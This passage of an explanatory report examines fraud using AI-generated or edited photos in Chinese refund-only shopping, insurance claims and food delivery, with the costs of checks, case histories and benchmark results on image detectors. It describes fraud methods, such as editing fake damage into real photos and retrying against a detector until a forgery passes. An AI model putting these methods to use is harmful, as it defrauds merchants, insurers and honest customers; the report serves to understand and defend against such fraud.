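| Half of all cheats stop | 41% | 1.5% |

If the insurer investigated 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims, it would expect to find about 59 false ones in the original situation, 114 if cheats had learned to avoid being flagged, and 30 if they had stopped cheating. These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Investigators would have to check the car or an outside record, not just the photograph.

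The sample would cost €560,000, less than 3% of the €21 million saving. In the original situation, investigators would expect to recover only about €76,000 from the false claims they found in it. But the sample would also give the insurer examples of fraud that its score had missed, which it could use to retrain the model. Derrig likewise recommends that insurers building a sorting system start with a random sample of claims, before deciding which flags to use.

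## Refunds without returns in Chinese online shopping

The European insurer could afford to investigate suspicious claims because its average payout was over €1,000. Many refund claims on Chinese shopping platforms are for less than the price of a sandwich, so nobody can afford to investigate them that way. Platforms settle many of these claims with a *refund without return*, also called "refund-only", like the one the buyer of the broken cup received.

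### How a refund gets approved

Buyers on Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin, three of the largest platforms, pay the platform, mostly by bank debit or mobile wallet. Zhang and colleagues explain that a dissatisfied buyer therefore has to settle with the platform, whereas a credit card customer could turn to her bank. The buyer complains in the platform's chat window while software scans the messages for certain keywords. If it finds enough of them, the platform may approve the refund before the shop replies. Otherwise the shop can ask for evidence and then agree or refuse. If it refuses, the buyer can take the dispute to the platform, where a chatbot proposes settlements. If she rejects them all, a person decides.

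Platforms use different criteria to approve refunds automatically. Zhang and colleagues classify Douyin as using price, Taobao and JingDong as using the buyer's record, and Meituan, which delivers food, as using the type of goods. In practice, a platform may use several of these at once. An electronics seller said that an ordinary account's first few requests are approved automatically, and a worker at Meituan described refunds that require "just two pictures". A worker at Dewu, another marketplace, thought that software should generally not settle refund-only claims, because they may indicate abuse.

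Refunding buyers without requiring returns saves time and postage and wins buyers' trust. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, says that the policy was meant to make it easier for consumers to assert their rights, but that some platforms now favour buyers so heavily that they leave room for abuse (quoted in Cai (蔡), 2026, *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*). By December 2025 the leading platforms had begun to scale back the policy, according to *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025).

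### What happens below 20 yuan

An after-sales worker who handles Taobao disputes told Zhang and colleagues that refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan, a little under $3, are "basically directly approved". The worker described the money as an internal loss.

As in audit theory, tolerating some fraud can be the cheapest policy. If a careful check costs 7 yuan in labor and is never wrong, it saves money only when more than 35% of 20-yuan claims are false.

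The share of false claims may not stay low, though, because a cheat claiming less than 20 yuan may not even need to generate a picture. The limit caps the gain from each false claim, but people can still make many of them. A cheat might spend 10 yuan to set up an account that gets three refunds before the platform looks at it more closely. Three items at 19 yuan each, resold at half price, bring in 28.50 yuan, for a profit of 18.50. That is little reward for the effort with one account, but several hundred accounts would make thousands of yuan. Anyone who knows the limit can also stay under it by placing five small orders instead of one large one.

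How long this continues depends partly on who bears the loss. If the platform pays, as the Taobao worker implied, it will notice the total rising and can lower the limit. But merchants usually absorb the losses, and then no share of false claims would make a 7-yuan check worthwhile for the platform.

### Cheating before, during and after the claim

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms, one of whom had done both. They sorted the frauds these people described into four phases of an order.

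In the first phase, before anything ships, organised groups register accounts with grey-market phone numbers and use them to collect discounts. They may add items to a basket until a discount applies, then get refunds on most of them. Some groups run warehouses solely to process returns and pocket the platform's shipping subsidies. Generative AI gives each account a believable history, which gets it past software that looks for robotic behaviour.

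Buyers submit forged pictures during the dispute. Participants had seen photographs doctored to show mould on durians or cracks along the edges of shoes, and others in which red goods were recoloured pink so that the buyer could claim the wrong item had come. A fruit seller found that one doctored photograph had gone to four shops at once. Cheats also forged chat messages in which a merchant seemed to agree to a refund. Some buyers damaged the goods for real. They tore holes in clothes, broke mirrors, and snapped one part of a necklace whose other parts they could reuse. AI-image detectors would not catch these buyers, because their photographs are genuine.

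The third phase is the return, if there is one. Platforms often refund the buyer before the shop receives the parcel, so a buyer can send back a counterfeit. She can also send the real goods and then ask the courier to reroute them to her.

In the last phase, buyers pressure the seller in conversation. Some threaten bad reviews. Some search a product page for words that advertising rules prohibit, complain to the regulator, and offer to withdraw the complaint for money. Others persuade a merchant to pay them privately on the messaging app WeChat and then claim a second refund from the platform.

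Much of this cheating doesn't require AI, and the interviews can't show how common any of it is. Participants spoke from memory, Zhang and colleagues did not interview any cheats, and merchants could not report forgeries that had fooled them.

### Checks that cost more than the goods

The people interviewed had tried many ways of telling true claims from false ones:

| Check | Why it can work | Why it fails |
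|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | A plastic phone case rarely snaps neatly down the middle | Newer generators draw believable damage |
| Extra angles | A generator may draw the same object differently from each side | Buyers refuse, or say they have thrown the item away |
| Live or unboxing video | Video is harder to fake than a still | Most buyers decline, and some cheats can feed a prepared video to the camera |
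| Data stored in the image file | It names the device and the time | Cheats can forge it, and platforms lose much of it when they compress uploads |
| Reverse image search | It finds pictures copied from the web | A newly generated picture has no earlier copy |
| Account history | Frequent refunds stand out | A new account starts clean |
| Code on the product | It ties the picture to one item | It does not show whether the item is damaged |

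Zhang and colleagues recommend taking codes further by putting a random pattern that a forger can't guess in each parcel. This would stop a cheat from using one picture to claim refunds from four shops. But a buyer who has the parcel can photograph the real pattern and edit in only the damage. Lu, in *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds*, describes buyers who already edit damage into real photos, having photographed the fruit they received and asked an AI tool to make it look mouldy.

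Even a check that works may cost too much. The fruit seller earns about 1 yuan per order, so a false 20-yuan refund wipes out the profit on twenty orders, but so does spending 20 yuan's worth of labour to fight it. Twelve of the 17 merchant-side participants said that assembling proof was a far greater burden for them than complaining was for the buyer. A seller who takes more than a few minutes to reply may lose points on the platform's service score, and one bad review can cost more than several garments. Many sellers therefore grant the refund. The platform's staff also have little reason to look closely, because they have response-rate targets and piles of tickets, and one said that nobody rewards them for stopping a fraud. Under the theory of audits, the manager should be someone who gains from auditing, but these workers lose by it.

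Two other checks are meant to remove the gain from lying. The first is to offer a return or an exchange. An honest buyer loses nothing of value by sending back a broken cup, but a cheat would have to give up a good one. A clothing seller said that suspect buyers turn such offers down because "they want money". The offer works no matter how convincing the forged picture is, though someone still has to pay the postage and check what is in the box.

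The second is to have the buyer destroy the goods on camera, which saves the postage and stops a cheat from keeping a free item. Li describes a shoe seller in Yiwu who asked a buyer to cut up a pair costing just over 10 yuan and film it. The buyer had worn the shoes for several days before complaining about the stitching. The buyer first sent what looked like an AI-generated clip, and cut up the real shoes only when the seller insisted. Cai describes a dress shop that made the same kind of bargain and received a photograph of fabric with a neat sawtooth cut but without the dress's bow or pattern. When the owner pointed out the oddities, the buyer dropped the request, then filed it again the next day and asked the platform to step in. The owner refused, and the platform refunded the buyer anyway. This method removes the gain from cheating only if the buyer really destroys the goods, and the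 seller has to judge that from another image that could also be fake.

### The crab video

On 17 November 2025 a shopper bought eight live crabs from an online seller surnamed Gao in Jiangsu province. The next day the shopper reported that six had arrived dead and sent photos and videos of them. Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27.

According to Li, it then bothered her that the crabs' legs stuck up stiffly and that the flaps on their undersides were turned in a way that didn't fit a natural death. She also noticed that one video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each.

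Gao had shipped four males and four females, so either video could have been true on its own. The contradiction between the videos exposed the forgery, rather than her record of the order. A cheat who sent only one video would have avoided the contradiction.

The buyer did not answer Gao's messages. After she posted a video about the case, she received a complaint that she had infringed someone's privacy, and strangers later threatened her. On 28 November, with a friend's help, she reported the case to the police in Guangzhou. They found that the buyer had made the earlier video on a phone, and ordered eight days of administrative detention, which does not require a criminal conviction. Gao got the full refund back.

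Eight days in detention is a heavy penalty for cheating a seller out of 195 yuan ($27). If it hurt the buyer as much as losing 2,000 yuan, catching about 9% of such cheats would satisfy the deterrence condition. But the seller who caught this buyer knew crabs and spent ten days pursuing the money, and most sellers would have given up.

### Small sums and police thresholds

A citrus shop in Jiaxing kept better records than Gao. China Daily (2025) reports that the owner films every parcel before it leaves, noting the fruit's colour and size and the serial number on the packaging. Over three months, several buyers sent photographs of rotten, shrivelled or infested fruit and asked for refunds. His daughter found what looked like a trace of a watermark in one picture. The platform rejected her complaint for lack of evidence and said it could not tell whether the images were AI-generated.

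Packing videos are weak evidence in a dispute like this. They show that the fruit was sound when it left the seller, but fruit can rot on the way, so they can't disprove a buyer's claim that it arrived rotten.

The disputed orders came to less than 1,000 yuan ($142), too little for the police to open a fraud case. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told China Daily that smaller frauds can still lead to a fine or detention, as happened with the crab buyer. Publicity seems to help sellers. China Daily also describes a toy seller who won an appeal over a 50-yuan plush toy only after the story spread on social media. A toy seller in the interview study also got 50 yuan back after the media took an interest, so both sources may be describing the same case.

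A court in Hunan province handled a larger case in 2026. *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (CCTV News, 央视新闻, 2026) reports that a man in Hengshan county placed more than 100 orders for expensive fruit in four months, used AI to make the fruit look rotten, and claimed refunds without returns. He resold the fruit cheaply online and to friends. The court counted 60 large durians and five boxes of cherries, worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300) in total, or roughly 250 yuan each.

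The police also seized 75 phones from his home. Producing the pictures was probably easy, but he would have needed many phones if the platforms were watching for accounts and devices with too many refunds. The check on account history therefore seems to have made the fraud more expensive, though not enough to stop him.

He had repaid everything before the trial, and on these facts alone he might have expected a sentence of six to nine months, possibly suspended. Because he had a fraud conviction from 2024, the court gave him a year in prison and a 5,000-yuan fine. A platform had gone to the police. It could see all his claims for spoiled fruit, while each shop would have seen only one or two.

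This also hurt honest people in Hengshan. Platforms marked the whole county as high-risk, and sellers would not ship to addresses there. A police officer said that for a time nobody in the county could buy durians or cherries online.

Without the platform's data, a seller may need a lot of time and money to catch a single cheat. One durian seller, whose buyer had received an automatic refund, drove more than 1,600 kilometres round trip and found the packaging, with the fruit already eaten. The buyer was detained for seven days and had to repay the money. 快科技 (Kuai Keji) reports the case in *AI造假骗单坑哭无数商家 微信警告：后果比你想得严重* (2026), an article about a warning from WeChat, and adds that people now sell lessons in refund fraud and that gangs register accounts in bulk to file claims together.

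### What the platforms have changed

Platforms have cut back refund-only and also added software to examine the pictures. In January 2026 the sister platforms Taobao and Tmall introduced a model that helps merchants spot and report AI-generated or AI-altered images, according to OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China*, another entry, mentions detection tools from the authorities.

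Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI services to put visible and hidden marks on what they generate, which helps such software a little. But as Zhao points out, cheats can remove the marks or use a foreign tool. One seller in the interview study said that the shop's detection tool checks mainly for watermarks and finds nothing once somebody has removed them.

The proposals from lawyers and judges focus more on how claims are handled than on the pictures. Wu would let software settle ordinary small claims, but would send large orders, new accounts and frequent refunders to a person who compares the shop's packing video with the courier's records. As with the European insurer's scoring, cheats who know the flags can evade this by waiting until their accounts are older and keeping their orders small. Song Jian, a judge in Beijing, told CCTV News that platforms should not leave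 risky orders to an algorithm or push all the losses onto merchants. The court report also advises merchants to insist on seeing the goods when a claim looks suspicious.

Closing accounts achieves less, because banned buyers can open new ones. Cai reports that blocking a buyer is also slow, because the shop has to submit evidence and wait for the platform to review it. In the meantime, the buyer can keep ordering and complaining.

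### The same fraud in American shops

American retailers have received similar pictures, but they usually set their own refund rules. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes a customer who sent the bedding company Boll & Branch photographs of torn sheets. The cotton in them had not frayed the way cotton does, and one photograph carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and heard nothing more.

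A customer sent Bogg, which makes large plastic tote bags, a photograph of twisted straps. Bogg replied with instructions for untwisting them, and the customer then sent the same photograph with a rip added. Bogg doesn't always ask for defective bags back, because they are bulky to ship, but it now requires a return before paying a suspicious claim.

Both shops did what many Chinese sellers would like to do, and no platform overruled them. Their prices also help, because a ten-minute video call with a clerk earning $24 an hour costs $4, which is trivial for a $489 duvet set but half the price of the broken cup.

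These cases don't show how common the fraud is. In Modern Retail, the head of Yofi says that AI-made refund claims have "exploded overnight" and that the company now sees them daily. An executive at Signifyd expects a bigger problem within six months. Both companies sell fraud prevention, so these statements also serve as advertising. The retailers report much less. Bogg sees AI-made pictures a couple of times a month, and Boll & Branch found a handful when it reviewed recent tickets, though its chief executive concedes that some probably got through.

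Modern Retail reports that about 14% of returns are fraudulent, at a cost of over $100 billion a year, citing the National Retail Federation, a trade body, and Happy Returns, which handles returns for shops. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites the same two organisations for a lower figure of about 9% of $849.9 billion in returns in 2025, or some $76 billion. Both totals cover every kind of return fraud. Experts told Modern Retail that AI images are still not the most popular technique, and that one established method is to alter return labels so that an empty box seems to have reached the shop.

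### Honest buyers, and sellers who call real damage fake

Nearly all this evidence comes from sellers, platforms and the police, and the problem looks different for buyers. An honest buyer would have to start filming the unboxing before she knows anything is wrong, and few people film every parcel. Someone planning a false claim has good reason to film one, perhaps after swapping in a broken item. A rule that requires such a video may therefore favour organised cheats over honest customers.

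Asking buyers to film the damage afterwards is fairer, but it still excludes many honest people. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and 90% of the cheats and 60% of the honest buyers can't or won't send a video. A shop that refuses everyone without one stops 45 cheats and turns away 570 honest buyers. Only about 7% of the refused claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims.

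Sellers can go wrong in the same way when they judge whether damage is plausible. The toy seller in the interview study rejects claims of very severe damage because normal use wouldn't cause it, but a lorry might cause such damage. When Zhang and colleagues report that a merchant spotted a fake, their only evidence is usually the merchant's own account.

A merchant saves money if the damage a buyer reports turns out to be fake, and some merchants have learned to use the suspicion of fakery to pay smaller refunds. One clothing seller described tactfully hinting that a buyer's photo might not be real, waiting until the buyer lost confidence, and then offering a partial refund. This may work just as well on an honest buyer who can't prove that her photo is genuine. A Meituan worker admitted that suggesting a photo might be AI-generated was sometimes "just a stalling tactic", because staff had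 no way to check further.

Sellers can forge pictures too. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025) mentions some who use AI images to suppress bad reviews. Many more seem to use AI to generate their product pictures. ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026) reports a survey of 1,334 people during the November 2026 Singles' Day sales. Of those surveyed, 81.5% said they had noticed more AI-generated product images than before, and 89% called them an upgraded form of misleading photography. These are shoppers' impressions, and some will have mistaken ordinary photographs for AI images. One student waited a month for a dress and received a wrinkled garment with a different hemline.

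A buyer might complain that a dress does not match its listing. To judge the complaint, the platform would compare her photograph with the shop's, but it has no more reason to trust the shop's photograph than hers.

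## Insurers and generated damage photos: can software spot the fakes?

A driver with a dented door can often file a claim from her phone. She uploads photographs of the dent with a short account of the accident, and the insurer prices the repair from them. Home insurers can handle claims for a stained armchair or a cracked table in much the same way. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, warns that phone-based claims make forged accident photographs easy to submit, and that even highly trained experts struggle to identify them.

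At some insurers, software examines damage photos before people do. InsuranceNewsNet's *Deepfake detection software helping insurers fight fraud* describes the process at Repwest, which insures customers of the moving company U-Haul. Claimants upload their photos, and a program made by Attestiv checks them. People handle the claims it flags as suspicious, and the rest can go through faster. Because the software alone determines which photos are flagged, a forgery that gets past it may face less scrutiny than it would have without the software.

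### What the insurers' totals count

Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, reports that it found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. In 2024, it found over 12,700 worth £127 million (Araullo, *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims*). Much of the increase may come from Aviva's purchase of another insurer, Direct Line, in July 2025, because the 2025 total is the first to include it.

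Aviva says more claims now include AI-generated images and altered documents, especially in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many. The average suspect claim was worth about £12,700, more than most dents cost to repair. Aviva describes people inflating injuries, lost earnings and the cost of hiring a replacement car. In one case, fraudsters caused a real collision to claim £470,000.

At Admiral, another British insurer, detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims rose by 71%, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) attributes the rise to exaggeration and better detection. Better detection alone could explain it, since an insurer that went from catching 35% of its fraud by value to catching 60% would report a 71% rise even if fraud had not increased. Admiral's examples include a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged,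 but also images edited in Photoshop and pictures of broken luggage copied from the internet. Admiral calls many of the images amateurish.

Others have attributed the whole amount to AI, as Honest John does in its headline, *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026). OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written database entry, attributes over £230 million of fraudulent claims to AI tools. Neither insurer's figures support this. The totals also exclude undetected forgeries, so they could fall if forgers got better.

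Verisk (2026) surveyed 300 insurance claims professionals and 1,000 American consumers. Of the professionals, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, 43% that they could judge digital media at scale, and 32% that they could identify a deepfake. Two-thirds of the professionals thought that fraud with digital media often goes undetected. Among consumers, 36% would consider altering a claim image or document even against the insurer's rules, and 13% thought it acceptable to create pictures of damage that never happened. These figures reflect opinions and intentions, and Verisk has a commercial interest in them because it sells fraud analytics to insurers.

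### What a detector looks for

Most detectors learn to recognise pixel-level differences between real and generated pictures by training on large collections of both. A camera sensor adds fine random noise and a faint pattern specific to that camera. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture and then expand it, which smooths away some of this noise and leaves regularities among neighbouring pixels.

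*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines a picture in several ways. It subtracts from each pixel the average of the pixels around it, which leaves only fine detail. It also shrinks the picture and enlarges it again to see what gets lost, and compares the red, green and blue channels. A separate part measures how the picture's detail divides between fine and coarse patterns, and in which directions those patterns run. The detector combines these measurements into one probability that the image is generated. Removing any one of the filters lowered its accuracy by five to seven percentage points.

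*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes a detector that learns only from real photographs, so it doesn't need retraining for each new generator. It predicts each pixel from its surroundings and measures how surprising the actual picture is.

Other methods check for inconsistencies within a picture, such as lighting that doesn't match or noise that changes at the edge of a dent. AI models that can read images may also detect scenes that make no sense.

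Besides the pixels, an insurer can check the photo's file, which may record when and where the photo was taken. Vaarhaft, a company that sells image checks, recommends comparing this data with the policy and the claimant's account. Debevoise suggests asking for the original file, which is more likely to have kept the data. But Chinese shops found that cheats can forge it and ordinary compression can delete it.

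A generator's watermark, visible or hidden, is good evidence that an AI tool made or altered the picture. The absence of one is little evidence that the picture is real, because cheats can avoid or remove the marks, sometimes just by cropping. Even a genuine watermark doesn't prove the claim is false, since an honest driver may have used an AI tool to brighten a photo she took at night.

Vaarhaft also describes reducing each photograph to a short fingerprint and comparing it with fingerprints from earlier claims. Small alterations to a photograph change its fingerprint only a little, so the method could catch the kind of fraud Admiral found, in which a claimant submitted the same damaged car twice with different number plates. It works on both real and generated pictures, and the claimant can't alter the insurer's archive. However, it can't recognise a picture that nobody has submitted before.

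### Unfamiliar generators and compressed files

Detectors do very well on pictures from generators they were trained on. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), one detector classified 99.1% of images correctly when the fakes came from ProGAN, an old generator whose images were in its training data. When the fakes came from the newer R3GAN, its accuracy was 48.5%, which is about chance.

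Newer generators cause the same difficulty. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and matched them with as many real ones. They tested 15 existing detectors without retraining them, and none classified more than 55.4% of the images correctly. Three detectors each caught at most 0.2% of the fakes because they labeled almost every image real.

Retraining helped a great deal. After training on 12,660 of the images, Ding and colleagues' own detector classified 88.5% of the others correctly. But its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections, which included images from generators absent from its training data.

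Messaging apps and claims portals may also compress a claimant's photograph. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from 42 generators before and after blurring, compression, added noise and other processing. They measured how often a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real photograph, so guessing would score 50%. On their hardest images, one detector they had retrained fell from 85% to 63% after processing. The best retrained detector still reached 75%, while the best without retraining reached 55%.

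Some of the processing was harsher than anything a claims portal would do, but Gushchin and colleagues found that repeated compression made detection worse even at its mildest setting. Processing generally made specialised detectors both miss more fakes and wrongly flag more real photographs, so a poor-quality file can also put an honest claimant under suspicion.

### Small edits to real photographs

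A person making a fraudulent claim can usually photograph their own car and add a fake dent to the image, which leaves the number plate, the driveway and nearly all the pixels genuine.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested edits of this kind on 30,000 real photographs. Half the edits covered no more than about 4% of the picture. Many editing tools rebuild the whole photograph when they change one part, which leaves faint traces everywhere. Two commercial detectors classified over 90% of images correctly when those traces were present. When only the edited patch differed from the original, their accuracy fell to about 55%, and they caught 10% and 12% of the edited photographs.

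These detectors had therefore been recognising how a tool processed the picture rather than the invented part. In a further test, one academic detector flagged 91% of real photographs that had gone through the rebuilding step with nothing false added. Common editing programs already produce pictures in which only the patch has changed, so a cheat may evade these detectors without knowing anything about them.

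Smaller tests also suggest that edits are hard to catch. In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), a commercial detector caught 55 of 100 edited photographs. The claims professionals in Verisk's survey were more confident about detecting edits than deepfakes, but these results offer little support for that confidence.

People do not do much better. Nebioglu and colleagues showed pictures to 153 people, who judged 63.8% correctly when the tool had rebuilt the whole photograph and 56.2% when only the patch had changed. Guessing would get 50%. *AI can create fake rental damage*, by SAS, which sells fraud detection software, shows readers three damage pictures and reports that 40% of people can't pick out the only real one, fewer than the two-thirds who would fail by guessing.

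Most benchmarks use fakes that researchers made for the purpose, but *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated in public, mostly through news and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. In one case, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared.

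The study's ten detectors that use only visual traces caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real photographs. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. On 37% of the fakes, though, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems answered "real".

Insurers might not get results as good as Gemini's, because general-purpose models can sometimes use information about public events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the blaze. Models have no such information about whether a particular driver's bumper was intact on a given day.

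### How much a flag proves

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, each with one photograph, and 2% of the photographs are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 real photographs. Only 27% of those 670 flagged photographs are fake, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all the photographs correctly.

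This detector is hypothetical and performs better than most in the benchmarks. The table applies some measured rates to the same 10,000 claims. The benchmarks did not use claim photographs, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% |
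| Ding and colleagues' detector, images like those it trained on | 87.3% | 10.3% | 1,184 | 15% |
| The same detector, one of the other collections | 65.3% | 25.7% | 2,649 | 5% |
| Average of the ten visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' test | 27.6% | 11.6% | 1,192 | 5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash in the same test | 60% | 1.6% | 277 | 43% |

Gemini misses more fakes than the invented detector, but its flags are more reliable because it raises fewer false alarms. If an insurer wanted 95% of flagged claims to be fake and also wanted to catch 90% of the fakes, its detector could wrongly flag only about one real photograph in 1,000.

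A flag in the first row can justify an investigation. At the European motor insurer's costs, investigating pays when at least 22% of the flagged claims are false, and the first row's 27% is just above that. At 5%, an investigation would cost €280 and save about €64 on average. The insurer could still combine such a weak flag with other red flags in a score.

No row comes close to justifying a refusal. If the insurer in the example refused all 670 claims, it would reject 490 honest claims to stop 180 fraudulent ones.

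A second detector can help confirm a flag, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 162 of the 180 fakes again but only about 25 of the 490 real photographs, and 87% of the claims flagged twice would be fake. Detectors that look for similar traces probably won't err independently, because a blurred or heavily compressed photograph may mislead both.

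Evidence from outside the image file gives better confirmation. Claims Journal (2026) advises investigators who suspect AI-generated material to inspect the site and visit neighbours, tenants and nearby businesses, who may talk to a visitor even if they would never answer an email. If doubts remain, the insurer can examine the claimant under oath, starting with broad questions to get a full account before asking narrower ones. These steps suit a claim for a damaged roof better than one for a €200 scratch. A cheaper step, which Vaarhaft sells, is to have the claimant retake the pictures through the insurer's own camera tool.

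An insurer also needs reasons it can explain. In *Financial Ombudsman Service's DRN 5844286*, the British body that settles complaints against insurers considered a case in which two engineers had independently concluded from photographs that a car's damage didn't fit the driver's account. The ombudsman found that the insurer, Watford, could rely on their opinions. The driver could have answered the engineers' reasoning by showing how the accident caused the damage. If a detector gives only a score of 0.93, an honest claimant has no reasoning to answer. Her own word may not help her much, since the ombudsman found the driver's unsupported account less persuasive than the engineers' opinions.

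### Real photographs called fake

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The test used 15 authentic photographs connected with the war between the United States and Iran, and 13% of the five tools' verdicts were wrong. One tool called six of the photographs fake, another called three fake, and two made no mistakes.

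The two tools that made no mistakes on real photographs were the worst at catching AI edits that changed what the pictures showed. One of them, Sightengine, caught five of 15 such edits, while a tool that had wrongly flagged one real photograph caught all 15. With so few pictures, the exact rates are unreliable, but an insurer choosing between these tools would face the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed fakes.

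The tools' results differed most on harmless edits. When Blachez and colleagues used AI to improve the lighting and blur the background, one tool flagged 27% of the pictures and another flagged 93%. In Verisk's survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. A claimant who does this with an AI tool to help the insurer may come under suspicion.

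Blachez and colleagues also describe a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café, which he had posted to counter rumours that he was dead. A detector gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background, and people shared that result as proof of his death. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, citing The Guardian, reports that AI tools also dismissed photographs of graves in Minab, Iran, that investigators on the ground later confirmed were real.

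Reporters could compare the café with other pictures of the same place, but few people will do that for a photograph of a wet ceiling. O’Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*, reports that an investigator at a British claims firm already worries about people dismissing genuine claim footage as AI. This is one person's concern, not a measurement, but insurers would struggle to measure the problem because their records don't distinguish an honest claimant who gives up after a refusal from a cheat who has been caught.

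### Whether detectors can keep up

Detectors have improved. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares detectors on recent generators. Three traditional ones average between 62% and 70%, while two built on modern vision models reach 83% and 87%. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the best detector averages 89.7% on 33 generators it wasn't trained on.

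Some failures are also easy to fix. A detector may rank pictures well but draw the line between real and fake in the wrong place. Gushchin and colleagues found one that gave fakes from a certain generator higher scores than real photographs about 92% of the time, yet caught only 35% of those fakes at its standard setting. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes moving the line by adjusting a single number, using about 100 sample images. An insurer with a stock of verified claims could do this often. Moving the line wouldn't have helped the older detectors that Ding and colleagues tested, because those hardly ranked fakes above real photographs.

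Detectors lag behind new generators because nobody can train on a generator's pictures until it is released, and cheats can use it in the meantime. The detector that averaged 89.7% across 33 generators scored only 76.3% on GPT-Image-2, a recent one from OpenAI. When The New York Times showed several detector companies the results of its tests, they replied that major updates were about to appear. The updates may well help, but insurers have to decide current claims with the version they have. Executives at an insurance technology conference in Las Vegas warned that AI-generated claims were outpacing the industry's defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026).

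The problem is more serious when a forger can use the detector himself. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes, and each new version of a picture has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing. The forger needs ten attempts on average, at a few cents each, and submits only the one that passes. The detector still catches 90% of fakes in a benchmark, but it catches none of the ones he submits. In the terms of audit theory, the detection probability *d* has fallen to zero while the fabrication cost *f* has risen by less than a dollar.

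This requires access to the same detector, or to one with similar blind spots. NewsGuard's researchers tested the free or cheapest version of each commercial tool, and a forger could do the same. If the insurer uses a different product, it will catch some of the pictures he selected. But the fakes that got past three-quarters of the systems in Yu and colleagues' test suggest that many would still pass.

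The insurer can make this harder by keeping its choice of detector secret, changing it from time to time, and not telling claimants immediately whether a picture passed. It can also watch for people who submit several versions. This secrecy also makes things harder for honest claimants, who need to know why the insurer doubts them so they can clear up the problem. If the insurer pays unflagged claims quickly, a forger can still tell from the payment that his picture worked.

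Unlike most shops, insurers keep old photographs and often keep the customer too, so they can recheck past claims with newer detectors and may catch a forger who passed the first time. In Admiral's announcement, Jon Radford of the Insurance Fraud Bureau warns that anyone caught may go on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it extremely difficult to buy insurance. But the insurer still needs to confirm a late flag, and by then the garage may have repaired the car or the driver may have sold it.

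## Deliveries, rental damage and expense receipts: comparing claims with outside records

A detector can examine only the picture it receives. Many events also leave records with third parties, such as the restaurant that cooked a meal or the bank that handled the payment. A verifier can check a claim against those records, but only if it requests them and uses what they show.

### A delivery that the customer could deny

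In late December 2025, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, ordered a poke bowl through the delivery company DoorDash. According to his account in the Daily Dot's *He matched your door windows perfectly*, a driver accepted the order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of a bag at his front door. DoorDash uses such photographs as proof of delivery, so the driver was the claimant in this case.

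Hobart knew no food had come, but he had to contact DoorDash himself. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* reports that customer service offered to replace the meal at once. DoorDash then investigated and removed the driver's account, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). Another Austin customer described the same trick by a driver with the same display name.

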